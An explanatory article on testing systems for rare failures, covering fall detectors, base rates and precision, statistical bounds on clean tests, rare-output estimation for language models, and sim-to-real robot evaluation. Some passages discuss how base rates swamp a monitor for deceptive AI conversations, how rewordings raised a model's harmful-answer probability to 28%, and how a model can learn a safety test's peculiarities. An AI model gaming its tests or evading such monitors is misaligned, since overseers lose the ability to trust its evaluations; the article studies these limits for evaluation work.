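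A detector for people with multiple sclerosis also worked with very little fall data. According to *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 review, its developers had 270 seconds of falls in more than 2 million seconds of recording. It detected 92% of falls, with 0.65 false alarms a day. This is apparently the same belt sensor that detected 50 of 54 real falls, so it doesn't count as a separate success. Unlike the other detectors, it also used wireless beacons around the home to track the wearer's location.

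### Generated video and the case for variety

Researchers don't see most falls by older people, but a video generator can produce thousands of falls that nobody has to perform. Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) examined in *OmniFall* whether such video can train a camera-based detector. They generated 12,000 short clips, 17 hours in total, each with a different person in a different scene. Their prompts varied age, build, skin tone, clothing, camera position, and the cause and direction of the fall. They also had to specify a startled or panicked expression, because the generator tended to make people smile as they fell.

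Researchers combined eight public collections of staged falls as a comparison set, with 101 people and 14 hours of distinct recordings. They trained the same video model on different sets of footage and tested each version on 818 clips of real accidents.

| Training footage | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest staged collection | 51.1% | 86.9% | 52.3% |
| Eight staged collections | 77.6% | 77.6% | 61.2% |
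| Generated video | 72.0% | 84.6% | 64.2% |
| Eight staged collections and generated video | 72.9% | 85.4% | 65.6% |

The model trained on generated video scored three F1 points higher than the one trained on the eight staged collections. It caught fewer falls but scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. None of these models was good at recognising someone who had already fallen and was still on the ground, which is when an alarm matters most. Sensitivity for this was only 33% to 38% in models trained on the eight staged collections, the generated video or both.

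Schneider and colleagues attribute the success of the generated clips to their variety. Realism is an unlikely explanation, since the staged footage shows real people dropping to the floor. Going from one staged collection to eight also supports their view, since it raised F1 by about nine points even though every fall was still staged. But the amount of distinct footage roughly doubled at the same time, so quantity may account for some of that gain.

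Another explanation for the generated clips' results is that the clips happen to look like the test. Half of the settings in the prompts were outdoors, and many of the accident clips show outdoor activities, but the staged collections contain none. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between collections using features extracted by a video model. By one measure, the generated clips were 61 units from the accident clips, while the staged collections were 104 to 164 units away. Their experiment did not separate the two explanations, but one that varied the number of people and places while keeping the share of outdoor scenes constant could.

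The accident clips come from online videos, not from care homes, where a camera would mostly record indoor scenes, often with furniture in the way. On one indoor staged collection, in which falls end partly hidden from view, the model trained on generated video detected only 29% to 38% of falls. Its advantage on online videos may therefore not carry over to a bedroom.

Schneider and colleagues also trained models to mark when each action in a video starts and ends. With features that mainly describe appearance, models trained on generated video scored 27.6% on the accident clips, compared with 20.3% for those trained on staged video. With features that mainly describe motion, models trained on generated video scored only 14.2%, compared with 26.4% for staged video. The generated people seem to have varied usefully in how they looked but not in how they moved.

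I would therefore expect variety to help a camera more than a motion sensor.

 

A camera-based detector has to work across different rooms, clothes and viewpoints, all of which a prompt can change. An accelerometer records only movement, and staging 35 types of fall did not bring FallAllD's signals much closer to those of real falls. Variety can matter more than realistic appearance. It is useful when it covers the ways real events differ from the training examples, which requires knowing which differences matter.

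### Measurements in physical units

FallLM performs only slightly worse on real falls than on staged ones. Aderinola and colleagues attribute this small drop to the model's impact label, whose levels are set in g. A peak of 2.5 g means the same thing in any dataset, but the exact shape of a volunteer's signal may not recur outside the laboratory.

A comparison with MrSQM supports this explanation. MrSQM also converts the signal into letters but has no impact label. Both methods lost about the same recall on real falls, but MrSQM's precision dropped sharply while FallLM's improved. The label therefore seems to have prevented false alarms.

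Physical units alone are not enough, since the detectors that Bagalà and colleagues tested also had thresholds in g. But FallLM's levels come from earlier research on human movement and count only as evidence for or against a fall, so a low peak doesn't automatically prevent an alarm.

Even with the units, FallLM misses soft falls after training on staged falls. Aderinola and colleagues conclude that a usable detector would have to combine the impact label with something sensitive to gentler falls.

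Measuring movement after the impact, as Palmerini and colleagues did, might narrow the gap, because a person who slides to the floor may also stay there. But volunteers lie still on instruction, so a detector trained on them might expect too much stillness. Palmerini and colleagues trained on real falls, so their results don't show whether these measurements would work for a detector trained on staged ones.

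### Testing the remedies on real events

Researchers had to test all four remedies on real events to learn that they worked. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, scores on staged or generated footage would have favored the wrong model. The model trained on the largest staged collection had an F1 score of 93.0% on new people from that collection, while the model trained on generated video scored 81.6% on new generated clips. On genuine accidents, however, the model trained on generated video scored 12 points higher than the other.

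A small test on real falls can mislead too. Palmerini and colleagues tested the threshold method of a fall sensor that had detected 12 of 15 real falls (80%) in its developers' trial. On the 143 falls from FARSEEING, the method detected 30.1% and raised 0.82 false alarms an hour, compared with about 0.05 in the original trial. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop in detection, since the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 15 runs from 52% to 96%. Differences in the wearers, their falls or the recording equipment probably affected the results. A detector that works for one group of older people may therefore need another test on real falls before a different group relies on it.

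Such tests are still uncommon. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*, reviewed 243 studies published since 2005. More than half relied mainly on staged laboratory falls, and fewer than a third reported real-world validation in older people. Only 21 met the reviewers' stricter criteria for real-world or mixed testing with people aged 65 or over, and several of those were short or took place in partly controlled settings.

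## What does rarity do to the meaning of a test score?

Even if a fall detector is tested on real falls, the result can mislead when falls are far more common in the test than in daily life. A detector that scores well may still produce thousands of false alarms for each fall it catches in use. The failure that an AI developer fears most may be even rarer, and a test of the model may not contain a single example of it, so a perfect score only puts an upper limit on how common that failure is likely to be.

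### How precision depends on the base rate

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, follows from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, *b*. Falls make up a share *b* of all events, and the detector catches a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. True alarms are therefore sensitivity × *b* of all events. The other 1 − *b* are not falls, and the detector wrongly raises an alarm for a fraction 1 − specificity of them. Dividing true alarms by all alarms gives:

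*precision = (sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]*

The best of the thirteen detectors that Bagalà and colleagues tested caught 24 of 29 real falls, for a sensitivity of 82.8%. It also raised 39 false alarms in 1,170 one-minute windows of ordinary movement, for a specificity of 96.7%. Falls made up 2.4% of the windows. With these values, the formula gives a precision of 38%, which matches the direct count of 24 real falls among 63 alarms.

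The test set pairs 29 falls with 168 hours, or one week, of recorded ordinary movement. If the wearer instead fell once in 1,000 days, roughly the rate that Bagalà and colleagues assume for older people, the detector would catch 0.83 falls on average over that time. At about five false alarms a day, it would also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 5,000 would be real.

That figure is only an illustration, because it combines the false alarm rate of patients with a severe balance disorder and the fall rate of older people in general. The detector's developers reported only 0.6 false alarms a day from healthy older people, and at that rate about 1 alarm in 700 would be real. The table below keeps the sensitivity at 82.8% and the false alarms at five a day, and changes only how often the wearer falls.

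| How often the wearer falls | False alarms per fall | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 5 | 1 in 7 |
| Once a week | 35 | 1 in 43 |
| Once a month | 150 | 1 in 180 |
| Once in 1,000 days | 5,000 | 1 in 6,000 |

This detector might be useful for a patient who falls every day. But if a patient falls once in 1,000 days, half of the detector's alarms would be real only if it raised just one false alarm in about 1,200 days.

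The same relationship is easier to use in the form of odds:

*odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)*

For the fall detector, the multiplier is about 25. A monitor that catches 90% of the conversations in which an AI model deceives its user and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would have a multiplier of 90. In a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations, an alarm raises the odds of deception from 1:1 to 90:1, so about 99% of the flagged conversations are deceptive. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, the odds after an alarm are about 90:10,000, and more than 99% of the flagged conversations are honest.

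### How pre-cut windows hide false alarms

A detector can have high specificity and still raise more false alarms than anyone would tolerate. Bagalà and colleagues give the example of a 48-hour recording, which contains 2,880 one-minute windows. A detector that wrongly raises an alarm in 100 of them has a specificity of about 96%, but its wearer gets about two false alarms an hour.

Specificity also depends on which windows the researchers keep. Bagalà and colleagues cut their recordings into 10,050 windows and discarded 8,880 that had little movement. None of the discarded windows had set off any of the thirteen detectors. If they had kept those windows, the best detector's specificity would have been 99.6% instead of 96.7%, with the same 39 false alarms.

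Broadley and colleagues found 22 studies that tested detectors on real falls. Eleven scored windows or other extracted events, six scored continuous recordings, and five didn't make their approach clear. One group assumed that each person makes 30 fall-like movements a day, only to calculate a specificity. Another reported a specificity of 0.99 on 3,466 non-falls. Because that figure is rounded, the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 18 to 51.

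Pre-cut windows can also make falls easier to detect. Researchers who know when a person hit the floor can cut the window around that moment, so the impact always appears in the same place. A device in use has to examine a continuous signal, in which a fall may begin anywhere in a window or run across several.

Aderinola, Palmerini and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Step*, took this help away. They trained detectors on windows cut around known falls but tested them on whole recordings from FARSEEING. Each recording lasts 20 minutes and contains one fall. The test works like this:

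1. The software moves along the recording one second at a time and estimates the probability that the current window contains a fall.
2. Each second of the recording gets the highest probability from any window that covers it.
3. Where the probability stays above a threshold, the software raises a single alarm.
4. With a ten-second window, an alarm counts as true if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before impact to 20 seconds after. Every other alarm is false.

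Specificity is not very informative in such a test. All five detectors in the comparison had a specificity of about 1.00, so Aderinola and colleagues left it out of their table. But the detectors' average precision ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, and their recall from 0.73 to 0.87.

The tolerance is generous, though. Three of the detectors raised their alarms six or seven seconds before impact on average, with a wide spread. Earlier movements that happened to come shortly before the fall may have triggered some of those alarms.

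QUANT had the highest F1 score, 0.82. Aderinola and colleagues then tested it on 21 recordings from nine people whose data they had set aside. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it missed two falls. With a threshold of 0.4, chosen on the training data, it caught all 21 with a precision of 0.84.

A precision of 0.84 here means about four false alarms in seven hours, or 0.57 an hour. The detector that Palmerini and colleagues trained on real falls had almost the same rate, 0.56 an hour, yet its precision was 0.54. Most of the difference in precision comes from the base rate of falls. The 21 recordings contain three falls an hour, while Palmerini and colleagues had 143 falls and 180 hours of everyday life, or 0.8 falls an hour.

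The streaming test removes the artificial windows but keeps an artificial number of falls. At 0.57 false alarms an hour, someone who wore the device for 16 hours a day would get about nine false alarms a day. If they fell once in 1,000 days, about 1 alarm in 9,000 would be real. This figure is rough because it is based on four false alarms, and the minutes around a fall may not resemble the rest of the day.

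The base rate also affects the choice of threshold. Aderinola and colleagues chose theirs by treating a missed fall as twice as bad as a false alarm, and they note that the right ratio depends on where people use the device. With three falls an hour, that rule gives a sensible threshold. In daily life, the device would raise about 9,000 false alarms for each fall it caught, so under the same rule it would be better to switch it off. A carer would have to consider one missed fall worse than about 9,000 false alarms to justify using it.

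### What a clean test proves

QUANT caught every fall in its final test, but 21 falls are few. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)^N = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

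*N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 21 falls, it gives an upper bound of 14% on the miss rate, or 13% without the approximation. A detector that misses one fall in eight could plausibly have passed the same test. The real uncertainty is larger because all 21 falls came from nine people.

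The rule also explains why developers of self-driving cars can't rely on ordinary test drives. A developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse than human drivers, who have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) also puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles.

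For a language model, 1,000 clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Much larger tests can still miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of 1 million is:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%*

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, about nine out of ten tests of a million conversations would find nothing. A developer would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Yet a service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

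These calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the scorer detects every failure. If a grading model detects only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6 ÷ *N*. Staged tests usually break the first assumption, so their bound applies only to the staged scenarios.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling, the reweighting method that Zhao describes, can also reduce the number of trials, because the tester deliberately includes more of the dangerous cases. The formula is:

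*estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, over all n tests, of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x)*

Here *p(x)* is how often situation *x* arises in real use and *q(x)* is how often it arises in the test. The value of *f(x)* is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one real session in 100,000 contains a certain dangerous situation, and a tester puts it in 50 of 100 test sessions. The tester gives each failure in that situation a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. If the system fails in 10 of the 50 dangerous sessions and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.00002 ÷ 100, or two per million. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need an average of 500,000 sessions to see one failure.

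Feng and colleagues use this idea to test automated driving in simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly behave normally, but software trained for the purpose makes them perform dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. This greatly reduces the number of test miles needed and keeps the estimate unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

The weights depend on an accurate estimate of normal traffic. If the dangerous manoeuvre is ten times as common as the tester believes, the estimated crash rate will be about ten times too low. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports a check of such an estimate at one roundabout. The simulated traffic produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and a realistic mix of crash types and severities. Few language-model developers could make a similar comparison for a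 rare kind of misconduct, because they have no equivalent of the police records that supplied the real crash data.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on a problem with known answers. The task was to estimate how often each of three very small language models, given random strings of text, would choose a particular next token (a word or fragment of a word). They selected tokens whose probabilities, measured on more than 4 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

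With a limited number of samples, ordinary sampling nearly always estimates the probability of a very rare output as zero, which can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller. Wu and Hilton instead used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the model more likely to produce a rare token, then corrected the estimate for favouring those inputs. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling and two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

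Their scoring probably made importance sampling look better than it was, however. Before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. A developer can't make that adjustment when the true failure rate is unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a measure that allows estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the token, so they estimated its probability as exactly zero.

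One of the extrapolation methods avoids estimates of zero by recombining parts of the model's internal activations from different inputs, but it overestimates the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method, which also works on activations, divides a rare event into a series of easier steps and multiplies their probabilities, so five steps with a 10% chance each give one in 100,000. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, while the older method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer the older method, which errs on the high side.

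Both experiments concern single tokens from tiny models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. A model's answers to the same question vary, so the paper estimates how often each question would get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

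To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers made a less safe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

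The estimate will leave out any harmful answer that the original model can produce but the altered model can't. Angell and colleagues prevented this by mixing some of the original model's behaviour into the altered one. But an answer that the altered model can produce may still never appear in 500 samples. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

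An accurate estimate for one question may also be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have considered the request safe.

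### Forecasting the worst cases

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, is a way to estimate how bad the worst untested question will be. Engineers can use it to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies it to the chance that a model shows a particular behaviour when it answers a question once. Even if the behaviour never appears in the test, some questions are more likely to produce it than others.

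The researchers first convert each question's probability, *p*, into a score:

*score = −ln(−ln p)*

They then look at how the highest scores grow with the number of questions. If the score exceeded by only one question in *n* is *s*, the theory predicts that for large *n*:

*ln(1 ÷ n) = a × s + b*

This is a straight line with constants *a* and *b* (this *b* is not a base rate). The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

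Suppose that the riskiest 1% of questions in a test have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as *n* grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The straight line implies that the exponent will shrink by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The riskiest question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest in a million about 1 in 340.

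The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that accurate. Their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest few.

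A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary pass or fail result from the same 900 requests might give no warning. Most of these forecasts, though, estimate the probability that the model will produce one fixed sentence of instructions, and a model can give the same help in many other words. The researchers used the fixed sentence because calculating its probability takes little computation, while estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires many samples.

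Angell and colleagues addressed this weakness by combining the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each of 7,725 reworded requests. They then used the estimates for a random 30% of the requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. However, most of the original requests presumably had rewordings in both groups, so this was easier than forecasting the response to a new kind of request.

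### Situations that nobody sampled

Both approaches can fail badly when the test leaves out a dangerous situation. The tester with 100 sessions, for example, estimated a failure rate of two per million. If a second dangerous situation, which the tester never thought of, arises once in 10,000 real sessions and the system always fails in it, the true failure rate is about 102 per million.

The 50 ordinary sessions in the test have only about a 0.5% chance of including this second situation. The tester will therefore almost certainly report two per million, and the calculated margin of error will not reflect the problem. If the situation happens to appear, the estimate jumps to about 20,000 per million. These errors average out over thousands of repeated tests, so the method is technically unbiased, but a developer who runs the test once will nearly always get a figure about 50 times too low.

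Extreme-value forecasts depend on a similar assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that test questions and real-world questions come from the same distribution, and its experiments vary only the number of questions. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has access to a company's payroll system. If no test question involves payroll, a line through the ten highest scores describes only the risk of other tasks, however far the developer extends it.

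Searching harder for dangerous inputs helps only if the search can find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would fail here because it depends on finding such inputs. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on a model's internal activity can eventually provide similar estimates for failures whose triggers are too hard to find.

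They also discuss testing on a range of inputs so wide that anything the model could meet in use has at least a tiny probability of appearing. That range would include the payroll case in principle, but its probability might be so small that no practical search would find it. Even a successful estimate would apply only to this artificial range, so the developer would still need to know how often the dangerous inputs arise in practice.

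A log of real use puts an upper limit on how common an overlooked situation can be, but that limit applies to each situation separately. A thousand situations, each occurring in one conversation in 10 million, would together account for one conversation in 10,000, and most of them would be missing from a sample of a million conversations.

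## Does a robot's score in simulation predict how it does in the world?

A failure rate from a simulator is useful only if the system behaves there as it would in reality. Roboticists can check this by running the same control software, called a policy, in a simulator and on a real robot. In the best simulators, policies now rank in nearly the same order on everyday tasks as they do on real robots. Simulated success rates are often far from the real ones, though, and accuracy on everyday tasks is weak evidence that a simulator can predict rare, dangerous failures.

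### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator has to calculate how things move and draw what the robot's cameras would see, and it can get either wrong. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) call these two parts dynamics and appearance in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*.

Contact is a particularly hard part of dynamics to simulate. Whether a gripper holds a plush toy depends on friction, the shape of both surfaces and how much the toy deforms. Simulators of soft objects commonly avoid the problem by fixing the object to the gripper, so even a robot with a weak grip never drops it. Zhang and colleagues instead let friction hold the object, and stop the gripper from closing once the contact force reaches a set level.

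Delay causes errors too. A simulator can carry out each command instantly, while a real robot's cameras, computer and motors all take time. If an arm moves at half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second leaves the gripper 5 cm from the position the policy is acting on.

Errors in appearance can be too small for a person to notice and still disrupt a policy. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated errors in appearance from errors in movement by mixing real and simulated parts in the same run, using a single policy. When the policy saw real camera images but the arm followed simulated movements, its performance didn't drop. When it saw simulated images and the arm moved as a real one would, its performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with rope and plush toys as well as a rigid block, found that realistic images and realistic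 movement both mattered.

An early remedy was domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's friction, colours or lighting during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that may include the real ones. It helped four-legged robots trained in simulation to walk in the real world, one of several successes listed in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019). But a policy can work well in the real world even when test scores from the simulator it trained in are misleading. Kadian and colleagues were among the first to measure directly how well scores in simulation predict scores in the real world.

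### The robot that slid along walls

In the experiment, a small wheeled robot had to reach a given point in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in the way. The researchers scanned the room in three layouts and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator used for a 2019 navigation competition. They then tested nine policies on five routes in each layout, three times each, in both the real room and the virtual one, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

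With the competition's settings, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between the two was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Kadian and colleagues also scored efficiency, which accounts for the length of the robot's path. Its correlation was higher, at 0.603, but simulation still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

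Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games. Some policies learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles, and the scoring counted their path as a straight line through the wall. The real robot stopped whenever it touched something, so this shortcut did not work.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with varying amounts of random error in the robot's movements. It matched reality best with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for efficiency, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. One camera-based policy that had trained with sliding scored 0.80 for efficiency in simulation with sliding on, 0.64 with it off, and 0.61 in reality. Later navigation research, such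 as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also switched sliding off.

The improved correlations are probably slightly too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best fitted these nine policies and then reported the fit for the same nine. Oddly, the best simulator moved the robot perfectly, which no real robot does. The researchers suspect that their model of movement errors was wrong for the conditions in the room. Adding a feature meant to make a simulator more realistic can make it less predictive if the feature is inaccurate.

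### Right order, wrong success rates

Robotics researchers usually report two measures of agreement. The first is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which Kadian and colleagues used:

*r = sum of (real − average real) × (simulated − average simulated) ÷ √[sum of (real − average real)² × sum of (simulated − average simulated)²]*

The sums run over the policies. A high *r* doesn't require success rates in simulation to match those in reality. One example is a task in *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot arm had to open a drawer, put a marker in it and close the drawer. Three policies, π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA, made 25 attempts each in reality and in simulation.

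| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real − average | Simulated − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 20% | +13.3 | +12 |
| π0 | 48% | 4% | +1.3 | −4 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% | −14.7 | −8 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 272. The sums of squares are 394.7 and 224, and the square root of their product is 297.3, so *r* is 272 ÷ 297.3, or 0.915. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but its success rates were 32 to 44 percentage points too low. Anyone who took those rates literally would think the best policy fails 80% of the time, when it really fails 40%.

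The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures only errors in how the simulator orders the policies. For each policy, the researcher finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real-world success among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, counting zero for any policy with no such pair. Swapping a good policy with a bad one therefore raises the MMRV much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

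For the drawer task, the MMRV is 0. In the task of putting fruit on a plate, GR00T N1.6 scored 20% in simulation and another policy, DreamZero, scored 12%. In reality, DreamZero was ahead, with 8% to GR00T N1.6's 4%. These two policies each contribute 0.04, the real gap between them, and the other three contribute nothing, so the MMRV is 0.08 ÷ 5, or 0.016.

Both measures are unreliable with so few policies. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six.

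### Simulators built from video of real scenes

PolaRiS, released in December 2025, turns a few minutes of video into a three-dimensional copy of a scene, and the user then adds computer-generated copies of objects. Jain and colleagues tested robot policies in six real scenes and their copies. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any single scene was 0.81. On Libero, an older benchmark with hand-built scenes, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although they ranged from good to poor in the real world. Tests on staged falls likewise fail to separate good fall detectors from poor ones.

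PolaRiS reaches a correlation of 0.9 only after Jain and colleagues briefly train each policy further on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data comes from about 350 demonstrations in other scenes, so it gets the policy used to how the simulator looks without training it on the test scenes. Without this tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Because of the tuning, however, the simulator scores a slightly altered version of the original policy.

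SimFoundry also builds its scenes from video, but Ranawaka and colleagues tested policies in it without any tuning on simulated data. Across seven tasks, with three to five policies each, the mean correlation was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. When they tested the same policies in PolaRiS under the same protocol, again without tuning, the correlation averaged only about 0.31 on six of the tasks. On the seventh, every policy scored zero in PolaRiS, so the correlation was undefined.

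That comparison puts PolaRiS at a disadvantage because its developers consider the tuning essential and supply a tuned version of π0.5. Ranawaka and colleagues left this version out of the comparison because they wanted to test existing policies unchanged, although it did succeed more often in their scenes. It is therefore still unclear whether PolaRiS would match SimFoundry on these tasks if every policy were tuned.

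SimFoundry's low success rates on the drawer task came largely from the difficulty of opening the drawer in simulation. When the simulated runs began with the drawer already open, the three policies scored 76%, 52% and 36%, much closer to the real robots' 60%, 48% and 32%. But the real robots still had to open the drawer, so the scores agreed better partly because an easier simulated task offset the simulator's excessive difficulty.

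The policies in these comparisons had learned from real demonstrations. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained policies on simulated demonstrations, and the simulated scores of those policies can be badly misleading. On the drawer task, π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 20% of real ones. After training on real demonstrations, it succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones. A developer who had only the simulated scores would have picked the version that succeeded a third as often in real runs.

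Across six versions of π0 and π0.5, trained on simulated data, real data or both, the correlation between simulated and real scores on the drawer task is only about 0.31. In another task, a two-armed robot trained only on a simulated copy of the scene threw away a piece of trash in 97% of simulated runs and in none of the real ones. A policy can learn the peculiarities of its simulator, much as an AI model can learn those of a safety test, and its score then partly measures how well it has learned those peculiarities.

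The light tuning that helps PolaRiS can be overdone. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three existing simulators and in 1,115 real runs. In REALM, the most predictive of the three simulators, the mean correlation with the real runs rose from 0.785 to 0.878 after tuning. Ten simulated demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse than before tuning at showing which changes to a task would make them fail.

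### Simulators that learn from video

Some newer simulators use a video model instead of explicit physics. The model receives the robot's commands and generates what the cameras would show next. In December 2025, Jain and colleagues found that one such open model, Ctrl-World, often produced impossible images when the robot touched an object. It also misranked policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22.

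By July 2026, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had a much better result. It generated 4,186 video runs from the opening camera images of trials in RoboArena, a large comparison of policies on real robots. The scores of eight policies in these runs had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on the real leaderboard.

The generated videos still contain errors, and an object sometimes vanishes while the robot is handling it. Jeon and colleagues have a vision-language model grade each run from 0 to 5, so that a policy gets credit for what it did before the object disappeared. This makes the ranking fairer, but if a cup vanishes from the gripper, the video can't show whether the robot would have dropped it.

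*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong correlations for a learned simulator on four tasks. On three of them, policies tended to do slightly better in simulation than in reality. Habitat's original settings also overstated the policies' real performance, by a wide margin, while SimFoundry understated performance on the drawer, so no single fixed correction would work for all three simulators.

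Agreement also varies with the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real attempts at picking up objects, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real attempts. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 once the other tasks were included. That comparison uses a single policy, so it tests whether the simulator predicts which tasks are hard rather than which policies are good. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation than in the real world.

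### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A developer who needs an actual success rate can use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method that works like this:

1. Draw a large random sample of situations, such as different objects in different positions, and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
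2. Pick some of those situations at random and run the policy on them in reality too.
3. Calculate the average difference between the real and simulated scores in these pairs.
4. Add that difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

*estimated real score = average of all simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs*

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. The developer repeats 50 of them with a real robot, which succeeds in 25 (50%), while the policy succeeded in 32 of the same 50 (64%) in simulation. The simulator overstates success by 14 percentage points on those trials, so the estimated real-world success rate is 70 − 14, or 56%. This is higher than the 50% from the real trials alone because it adjusts for the policy's lower simulated success rate on those 50 trials, which suggests they were harder than average.

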